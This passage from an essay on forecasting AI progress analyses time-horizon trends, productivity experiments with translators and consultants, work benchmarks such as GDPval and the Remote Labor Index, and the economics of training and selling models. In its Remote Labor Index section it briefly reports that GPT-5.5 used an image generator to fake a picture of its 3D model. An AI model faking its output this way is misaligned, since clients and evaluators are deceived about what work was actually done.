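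Another explanation, from Lewis, is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models are good at. METR's suite also changes as the tasks get harder. The easiest quarter consists mainly of very short actions, and most of the rest is HCAST, where each task requires many such actions in a row. Because errors compound over a long task, steady improvement on single actions would look faster once models reached the longer tasks. The horizon trend bends upwards at about the point where the suite shifts from short actions to HCAST.

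If one changes the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, an odd result that the same join may explain. METR fits a single slope to both kinds of task, and the extra successes make that slope steeper, which moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

Lewis's explanation for the 2024 bend is plausible, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The explanation does not easily account for a further acceleration. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, but warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. These data make a plateau in 2026 look even less likely, at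 least for easily checked tasks.

### Rules for the forecaster

A forecast of "exponential progress" should specify a quantity, a set of tasks and a success rate. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for reliable work, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. The choice of tasks can matter even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's logistic formula, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and the increase since March implies a doubling about every five months.

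In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart and forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The low level supports that argument, but the growth rate supports it less well, because doubling every five months is still fast. Neither figure is exact, since researchers may also have changed which jobs they gave to the agents.

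Forecasts should be scored on later data, because a curve with more constants will usually fit past data better whether or not it predicts well. Epoch AI's procedure does this by testing each curve on results that were not used to fit it. Errors in horizons should be measured in logarithms so that the latest model does not dominate the score. When the tasks change, running some older models on the new suite would show how much of a jump in results comes from the tasks.

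Epoch AI's eight candidates were all straight lines or accelerating curves. Those made of separate lines could have shown a slowdown, but none had a ceiling. Adding a few logistic curves with different ceilings would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives 98 hours a year later, 131 days gives 186 hours, and tenfold annual growth gives 270 hours. A logistic curve that had just reached its inflection point in November 2026 would stay below 54 hours.

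## Measuring what better models add to people's work

Time horizons and benchmark scores describe what a model can do by itself. Employers care about how much work gets done and how good it is, and a person usually still does part of that work. To measure what a better model adds, researchers can randomly assign workers different models, pay them all to do the same tasks, and compare the results.

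### Paying people to work with different models

In the 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the economist Ali Merali measured what better language models add to translators' work. In the experiment, 300 professionals translated 1,800 short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no model. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation with an average grade of at least 6.

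Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time by 12.3%, raised grades by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. Most of the increase in earnings per minute came from speed, since taking 12.3% less time for the same pay raises earnings per minute by 14%.

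Less skilled translators gained more. Merali split the translators by how long they took over the first text and found that ten times more training compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9%. The real gap is probably smaller, because both percentages are shares of roughly the same overall average time. The savings were about 90 seconds per text for the slower half and 21 seconds for the faster half. According to the same regression, with a model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the slower half took about ten minutes per text and the faster half about four, so the savings were about 14% and 9% of each group's own time.

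Merali's second experiment, published in December 2025 also under the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and making presentation slides. Participants again had one of 13 models or none. They earned $15 per task, or $30 if an expert rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

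Each additional year in a model's release date cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes. Ten times more training compute cut it by about 6%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among these models, so Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the other 44% to better algorithms. (The paper's discussion gives 58% and 42%, which fits its calculation better.)

That split is very uncertain. The estimated effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Compute could account for anywhere from none to all of the yearly gain. The two effects also come from separate regressions, so if models with more compute tended to be newer, the compute estimate includes some of the effect of algorithmic progress.

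The benefit of having a model also depended on the task. On analysis and writing, it raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the increase was only $0.34 and could have been due to chance. But participants had a plain chat window with few tools, so this result is weak evidence about current agents that can operate the software themselves.

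### What an assisting person hides

Merali also had experts grade answers to the analysis and writing tasks that the models wrote without human help. Those grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while the grades of people working with the models did not improve.

| Who produced the answer | Average grade out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
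| Person with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| Person with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Merali argues that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves, and that they pull better drafts down towards their own level. Participants may also have used the models for only part of the work, since they rated their own use at 3.6 out of 5. Pay does not explain the result, because a grade of 4.3 was too low for the bonus and handing in a strong model's answer unchanged would usually have earned more.

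The ceiling didn't appear in the translation experiment, where assisted grades rose with compute, perhaps because professional translators can more easily recognise a good translation.

An experiment with assisted workers can therefore mislead a forecaster, because people edit the model's answers. Their edits can hide a weak model's mistakes by correcting them, or a strong model's progress by undoing it. If edits undo the progress, a firm could buy better models for years with no improvement in quality, then gain more than a point at once when it starts using the answers unedited, even though the models had been improving all along.

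### Rising tides and crashing waves

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's answer needs no editing. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of each task, then had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them in at most 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that models had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as "minimally sufficient", an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

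The July 2026 revision has 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50% matched an average worker and 27% were better. For leading models on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of sufficient answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, the share will reach 88–97% on most tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

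Mertens and colleagues based the spring version on about 17,000 ratings of 3,000 tasks. They reported a rise from about 50% to 65% on tasks that take three to four hours, and projected 80–95% by 2029. The revised estimates imply about 58% for tasks of that length in mid-2024, so the additional data raised the starting estimate by around eight percentage points.

Success depended little on how long a task takes a person. In the revision, making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by 6.6 points, from 60% to about 53%, compared with 7.6 points in the spring estimate. In the logistic formula, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's software and research tasks, the log-odds fell by 1.08.

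They call progress along a flat curve a *rising tide* and progress along a steep one a *crashing wave*. The table shows the difference for two invented models that both succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks. "After" means after an improvement that lets each model handle tasks ten times as long with the same success rate as before.

| Task length | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after |
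| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 66% | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 66% | 60% | 82% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 60% | 34% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 53% | 15% | 34% |

Success rises by six or seven points at every task length with the flat curve, but by 26 points on ten-hour tasks with the steep one. That larger rise could surprise the people who do those tasks.

The slope also determines how much a given doubling time raises success rates. In the survey, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. But because the curve is so flat, a year of doubling at that rate raises the success rate only from 60% to 68%. With METR's slope, the same year of doubling would raise it to 86%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

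### Why the software result is different

METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which almost every model can do, but dropping the shortest ones only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The curves for individual models were also mostly flat, so the flatness doesn't come from averaging over many different models.

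Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more. A program either works or doesn't, and one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A marketing plan has many acceptable versions, and a longer plan doesn't necessarily have more steps that must all be right. In their model, the curve is steep when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on each other.

The format of the test may matter even more than the field. In computer and mathematical occupations, where one might expect a curve like METR's, the survey's slope was only 0.29. METR's agents had to produce work that passed a check, which often involved running it, while the survey's models wrote a short text that a person read. Answers were limited to 700 words whether the task was ten minutes or a week long, and a reader might not notice what was missing from an answer to the longer task. Mertens and colleagues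 argue that the word limit would, if anything, have lowered scores on long tasks, and note that 84% of answers were under 600 words.

### What the survey leaves out

A "minimally sufficient" answer may be good enough for an internal memo but not for a drug dose or a contract. *Rising Tides*, a newsletter commentary on the spring version, praises the survey's methods but criticises optimistic coverage for omitting this limitation. Mertens and colleagues had warned that near-perfect performance would take much longer, and that widespread automation could still be some way off where people can't tolerate errors.

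The survey also tests tasks in isolation from the jobs they belong to. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas a worker may have to find the right file, ask a colleague what a client meant or notice that the request is wrong. Gathering that information can be a large part of the work. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks language models can't do, so AI is more likely to change how work is divided between people and machines than to eliminate whole occupations.

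The tasks are also a selected group. GPT-4 first screened 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 63% where it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then removed examples that needed anything other than text. The high score for installation, maintenance and repair (69%, compared with 50% for legal work) therefore comes from the paperwork and advice in those jobs, not from physical repairs.

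### Scores on finished professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to testing what a client receives. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or other product with one made by an expert. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* reports that GPT-4o matched or beat the expert on 13.7% of tasks, and GPT-5 on nearly three times as many. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a figure Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*.

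More recent results use a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The rating doesn't provide a success rate against human experts, so it can't extend the earlier series.

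A stronger model can also do worse on such work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite a higher score on the firm's overall index. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower because it stopped working sooner.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours of human work and cost about $200. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as no worse than the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the AI's work passes.

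| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news report that lists the next two models at about 21%.

Not all of this rise came from better models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much better set-up for the July tests, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's standards. The measured rate also depends on the judge. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, but human judges gave it 6.3%, partly because the automated judge had trouble operating the software needed to inspect the files. In one project,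 GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model.

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index were level or rose slightly with human working time, an even flatter curve than in the survey, where longer tasks were slightly harder. Yet the odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, compared with about 1.4-fold a year in the survey. The survey's newest models date from August 2025, before most of the gains on the Remote Labor Index. A flat curve means that success rates on short and long tasks will rise together, but they can still rise quickly.

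High scores on either benchmark would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the Remote Labor Index leader, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

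### Whether each tenfold increase adds more or less

Only Merali's experiments relate paid work to training compute. The analysis of both uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which assumes that every tenfold increase in compute has the same effect. The 6% estimate for consultants and others is lower than the 12.3% for translators, but this is not evidence of falling returns, because the tasks differ and 12.3% is well within the uncertainty range around the 6%.

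A constant percentage effect can look like falling or rising returns. Suppose a task takes an hour with a 10^24 FLOP model, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the time by 12.3%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Minutes per task | Minutes saved by this step | Tasks in a 40-hour week | Tasks added by this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 60.0 | | 40.0 | |
| 10^25 | 52.6 | 7.4 | 45.6 | 5.6 |
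| 10^26 | 46.1 | 6.5 | 52.0 | 6.4 |
| 10^27 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 59.3 | 7.3 |

The minutes saved shrink with each step, while the number of extra tasks grows. The forecaster should use whichever measure the employer values. An employer with only 40 tasks to do each week gains the saved time, but the extra tasks matter more if there is always more work waiting. In the running example, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds 6.4 tasks a week, or 14%, for a worker who benefits as much as the translators did.

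Having any model matters more than either step. On Merali's fitted line for translators, a model trained with about 10^23 FLOP provides 55% of the benefit of the largest model in the experiment, which used over a hundred times as much compute.

The extra compute may also help more with some tasks than others. In their survey, Mertens and colleagues found that models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The running example holds algorithms fixed, so its gains might come mainly on short tasks.

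### When a job requires reliability

A reliability requirement can turn gradual progress into a sudden change. If a client accepts a project only when 20 independent features are all right, raising the success rate on each feature from 83.2% to 95.7% raises the acceptance rate from 2.5% to 41%. These two acceptance rates match the first and last figures for the Remote Labor Index. Real projects don't divide so neatly into independent features, but the example shows how a fairly modest improvement could produce most of that rise.

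If a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, an employer can make the model more reliable by giving it shorter tasks. On METR's slope, tasks need to be about eight times shorter to raise success from 60% to 80%. On the survey's flatter slope, they would need to be more than 4,000 times shorter, so splitting up the work hardly helps. In the survey, leading models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. At the survey's pace of improvement, raising success on tasks of a given length from 60% to 80% takes nearly three years, and going from 80% to 99% takes about nine more.

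Requiring more than 50% success also matters for work inside AI companies. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

The reliability an employer needs from a model depends on the cost of checking its answers. Suppose paying a person to do a task costs $50, checking a model's answer costs $10 and finds every error, and an uncaught error costs $500. If the check finds an error, a person redoes the task.

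| Model's success rate | Cost if a person does the task | Cost if a person checks every answer | Cost if nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $50 | $55 | $450 |
| 60% | $50 | $30 | $200 |
| 90% | $50 | $15 | $50 |
| 97% | $50 | $11.50 | $15 |
| 99% | $50 | $10.50 | $5 |

Below 20% accuracy, the model is not worth using. From there to about 97.8%, the employer should use it and check every answer, and each further percentage point saves 50 cents. Above 97.8%, checking costs more than the errors it prevents, and each further point saves $5. The employer's costs fall without a jump as accuracy rises, but the demand for people's time drops suddenly at 97.8%, from at least $10 worth on every task to none.

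An experiment that always keeps a person in the loop can't detect the change that comes when the employer stops checking the model's work. The employer's accounts wouldn't reveal it in advance either, because the saving per task grows by only $3.50 as the model's success rate rises from 90% to 97%. When the employer can stop checking depends as much on the cost of an error as on the model. If an uncaught error cost $5,000 instead of $500, the employer would keep checking until the model was right about 99.8% of the time.

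## Comparing the value of a better model with its cost

An employer only has to compare a model's price with the value of the work it saves. The developer also has to recover the cost of training the model, so it needs to know whether the value of a better model rises faster than the cost of making one. Altman's claim implies that value rises faster.

### Altman's claim in algebra

In *Three Observations*, intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. Let I = log₁₀ C, where C is training compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of intelligence. If value is exponential in intelligence, each unit multiplies value by a fixed factor m, and

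V = a · m^I = a · C^k, where k = log₁₀ m

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value follows a power law in compute. At a fixed price per operation, value grows faster than spending only if k is above 1, in which case ten times the compute makes a model more than ten times as valuable. Exponential value doesn't guarantee that k is above 1. Altman called the value "super-exponential", which means that m keeps rising. If m rises without limit, value eventually outgrows every power of compute.

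In this invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train is worth $10 million.

| Training cost | Value doubles at each step (k = 0.30) | Value grows 12-fold at each step (k = 1.08) | Value grows 2, 4, 8, 16, then 32-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| $100 million | $40 million | $1.4 billion | $80 million |
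| $1 billion | $80 million | $17 billion | $640 million |
| $10 billion | $160 million | $207 billion | $10.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $320 million | $2.5 trillion | $328 billion |

The figures in the last column grow super-exponentially, yet the $100 million and $1 billion models are worth less than they cost. A developer could go bankrupt before reaching the scale at which models become profitable.

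The available measurements give values of k well below 1. Merali's translators earned 16.1% more per minute with each tenfold increase in compute, so k is about 0.065, and doubling their earnings would take more than 40,000 times as much compute. Time horizons grow faster, roughly as C^0.454, so k is about 0.45 if an hour of work is worth the same in a long task as in a short one. For k to reach 1, a model that can do tasks twice as long would have to be worth 4.6 times as much. That is conceivable, because some projects are only worth handing over whole, but *Three Observations* does not measure this.

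When k is below 1, extra training eventually costs more than the value it adds. If an operation costs p dollars, the profit a · C^k − pC is highest when the training cost pC equals kV, where V = a · C^k is the model's value. A developer that captured all of that value should therefore spend a share k of it on training, or $6.5 billion for every $100 billion if k is 0.065. The best budget still grows if the model gains users or operations get cheaper. Investment can therefore keep growing exponentially without super-exponential value, but only while something else, such as the number of users, grows exponentially.

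### One training bill, many users

A training run can be worth its cost even when k is very small, because the developer trains a model once and all its users benefit. Suppose the people who use a model together earn $10 trillion a year, and a $10 billion training run produces a successor that makes them 1% more productive. The gain is $100 billion a year, ten times the cost of the run. If the run used ten times the compute of the one before, k is only 0.004. A single firm with a $1 billion payroll would gain $10 million a year and could not justify the run by itself.

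The developer keeps only part of the gain and must also pay for *inference*, the computation that runs the model for customers. In the running example, the larger model has 2.9 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 2.9 times as many operations to generate. The table adds invented figures for the developer's share of the gain and the inference cost, in billions of dollars over the model's first year.

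| Case | Gain to users | Developer's extra revenue | Extra inference cost | Training cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer keeps everything, inference is free | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Developer keeps 30% | 100 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Developer keeps 30%, half as many users | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| Developer keeps 20% | 100 | 20 | 15 | 10 | −5 |

Losing the whole market to a rival after six months has the same effect as having half as many users. Another 1% is harder to justify. If it required a $100 billion training run, repaying it from the $15 billion left each year after inference costs would take almost seven years.

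A model that costs more per attempt can cost the customer less per success. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and human oversight. Suppose a small model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a large one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. The small one costs $2 per success and the large one $3.33. If a person also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $12 for the small model and $8.89 for the large one.

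Inference costs do not seem to be cancelling out the recent gains. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how fast the length of tasks AI could complete grew when the AI could cost no more than a set fraction of what a person would. That length doubled about every three months even under the strictest limits, though AI systems may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

### A model of the developer's profit

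Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, combine scaling laws with a standard economic model of a firm. The firm has no competitors. It chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d, and the number of tokens t to sell. The price per token is

price = ω · f(q) − δ · t

where q is the model's quality, ω sets how much customers will pay for quality, and δ sets how far the price must fall to sell more tokens. Each customer buys only if quality is above some personal minimum, and the spread of those minimums determines f. In the most generous version, f rises in a straight line with quality. In the version Hao and Merrill treat as a reasonable default, it rises with the logarithm of quality. Quality itself grows roughly as n^0.3, provided the training text grows in step with the model.

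Training takes 6nd operations and selling t tokens takes 2nt. If a dollar buys E operations,

profit = price · t − (6nd + 2nt)/E

Comparing a model with a slightly larger one gives the condition for training the larger one:

tokens sold × (rise in price per token − rise in inference cost per token) > rise in training cost

Suppose a firm sells 10,000 trillion tokens, and a larger model would raise the price by $1.00 per million tokens and the inference cost by $0.40. The extra margin is $6 billion. That covers an extra training cost of $5 billion, but a firm with half the sales would lose $2 billion on the larger model.

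The main theorems set upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget grows as hardware improves. In the long run, doubling the operations per dollar can at most double the budget if demand is logarithmic, or multiply it by 3.6 if demand is linear. For a firm whose inference costs are small relative to revenue, solving the profit formula directly gives much smaller increases, about 35% with linear demand and almost none with logarithmic demand. If the firm has run out of training text, better hardware only makes the same training run cheaper, so doubling the operations per dollar halves the budget.

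Hao and Merrill then ask whether actual growth is profitable. They assume that each year training compute grows fivefold, hardware improves 1.37-fold and algorithms improve threefold. If demand is logarithmic in quality, their limit on growth is 4.1-fold a year, so they conclude that current growth makes sense only if demand is nearly linear in quality. This comparison mixes units, because the fivefold growth is in operations and the limit is in dollars. Spending grew about 3.6-fold a year, which is within the limit. But the limit is loose, and replacing it with the direct solution offsets this correction almost exactly, so their conclusion still holds.

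Even linear demand implies a k of only about 0.3 in this model. Altman's conclusion about investment can therefore hold without his premise about super-exponential value, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving, text doesn't run out and customers keep paying for quality at a nearly constant rate. Hao and Merrill rule out faster-than-linear demand by assumption. They also leave out competitors and the possibility that models speed up AI research, either of which could greatly change the answer.

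### What could make value rise faster

One source of convexity is a reliability threshold, beyond which customers can hand over whole tasks or stop checking the answers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents crossed a threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. OpenAI's revenue had jumped similarly with ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. A threshold may bring only one such burst, so a forecaster who expects more needs to identify the next threshold.

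Competition can also make a small improvement very valuable to the firm that makes it. If two models cost the same and every customer picks the better one, the slightly better model wins the entire market. Most of the firm's gain is revenue taken from its rival, so society benefits far less than the firm does. Real customers switch less readily than this, but they do move to new models quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue.

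Finally, a developer can use a better model to build the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the prospectus shows that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In a more modest example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves the company's models and cut serving costs by 20%. If such savings grow with each model, revenue from customers will understate what a better model is worth to its developer.

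### Falling prices and rivals

The price a developer can charge for a given level of ability falls quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This is slightly faster than the tenfold annual fall given in *Three Observations*.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find the cheapest model that reaches each score at each date on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. They calculate cost from the number of tokens the model uses and the price per token. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

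The exact rate at which costs fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the Epoch AI report, notes that developers may train models for the tests, and that real customers don't constantly switch to the cheapest option. It also reports that costs fall fastest for new abilities, by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score and by 32% a quarter two years later. This may be because the first developer to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up, though the researchers did not test this.

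At the average rate, a customer can buy the same score for 28% of the original price after six months. At that price, the developer of the original model needs 3.6 times as many sales to earn the same revenue, and rivals will take some of those sales. Cheap models also close part of the gap in loss as they approach the floor. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models, and concluded that a fixed level of ability would not protect a firm's market for long.

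Revenue does not have to fall when prices do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than computing costs fall, so total spending rises. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks free models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run. A developer that keeps improving its models benefits from both trends, but one that spent heavily on a single model and then has to match a rival's price gains little from them.

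### Revenue and spending in 2026

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Training, research and internal use took at least another $5.9 billion of computing, or 43% of the revenue left after serving costs. The rule that training should take a share k of the value captured would allow only 6.5% if k is 0.065. But the spending also pays for models that Anthropic hopes to sell to a much larger market later.

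In the third quarter, the two largest independent developers had similar growth and very different losses.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The revenues are not fully comparable. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share, as You and Bye point out.

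Growth has since become less certain. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Landymore, also the source for the operating loss in the table, largely blames a disappointing response to GPT-6.2, so a newer model evidently doesn't guarantee more revenue. Anthropic, meanwhile, has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for these commitments, and raises the possibility that demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

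The companies that own most of the data centres are spending far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. This money buys buildings and chips that will serve customers for years, so it is not the cost of one larger training run.

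Investors had become uneasy by November. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that those four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more in a quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. Customers seemed more committed. Of 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget. Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public in November. They doubted whether revenue would arrive soon enough to cover the spending, which is a different question from whether larger models are more useful.

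### Why revenue and compute rise together

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argues that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Between 2023 and 2025, the company's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts and its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent k is about 1. Anthropic's computing costs rose 3.8-fold and its revenue 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which gives a k of about 2 by the same calculation. Neither estimate measures how much value a model gains from ten times more training compute.

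Much of the capacity serves customers. A firm that sells ten times as many tokens needs far more machines to generate them, even if it never trains another model. Companies also buy capacity for demand they expect, 12 to 18 months ahead in Anthropic's case, so a strong sales forecast can raise compute before the revenue arrives. It is therefore hard to test Ord's point that revenue drives compute by checking whether revenue or compute rose first.

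Other factors contributed over the same period. Algorithms improved, developers launched coding agents, and more people learned what the models could do. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because adoption is incomplete.

A developer could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen customers a model trained with ten times the compute but otherwise the same, at the same price per token. It would then compare their spending with that of customers using the original model. The difference in spending, minus the extra inference cost, would be what the larger model adds to profit at that price. The test would have to run for months because customers need time to find new uses for a better model, and by then a rival may have changed the price.

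## Estimating the effect on the output of a whole economy

A model can be worth far more to its users than they pay for it and still have little effect on national output. If AI writes a firm's reports in seconds, but people take as long as before to gather the facts and agree on a decision, the firm will finish few extra projects. An estimate for a whole economy therefore has to include how much of the economy's work AI affects and how well more of that work can substitute for the work AI doesn't affect.

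### Share of tasks times cost saving

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement raises national productivity by the affected tasks' share of output times their average cost saving. If tasks that make up 5% of all costs become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources.

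Acemoglu started with tasks worth 19.9% of output that AI could affect, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of them within ten years, which leaves tasks worth 4.6% of output. Labour costs on those tasks would fall by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the tasks' total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in *total factor productivity* (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. By comparison, total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

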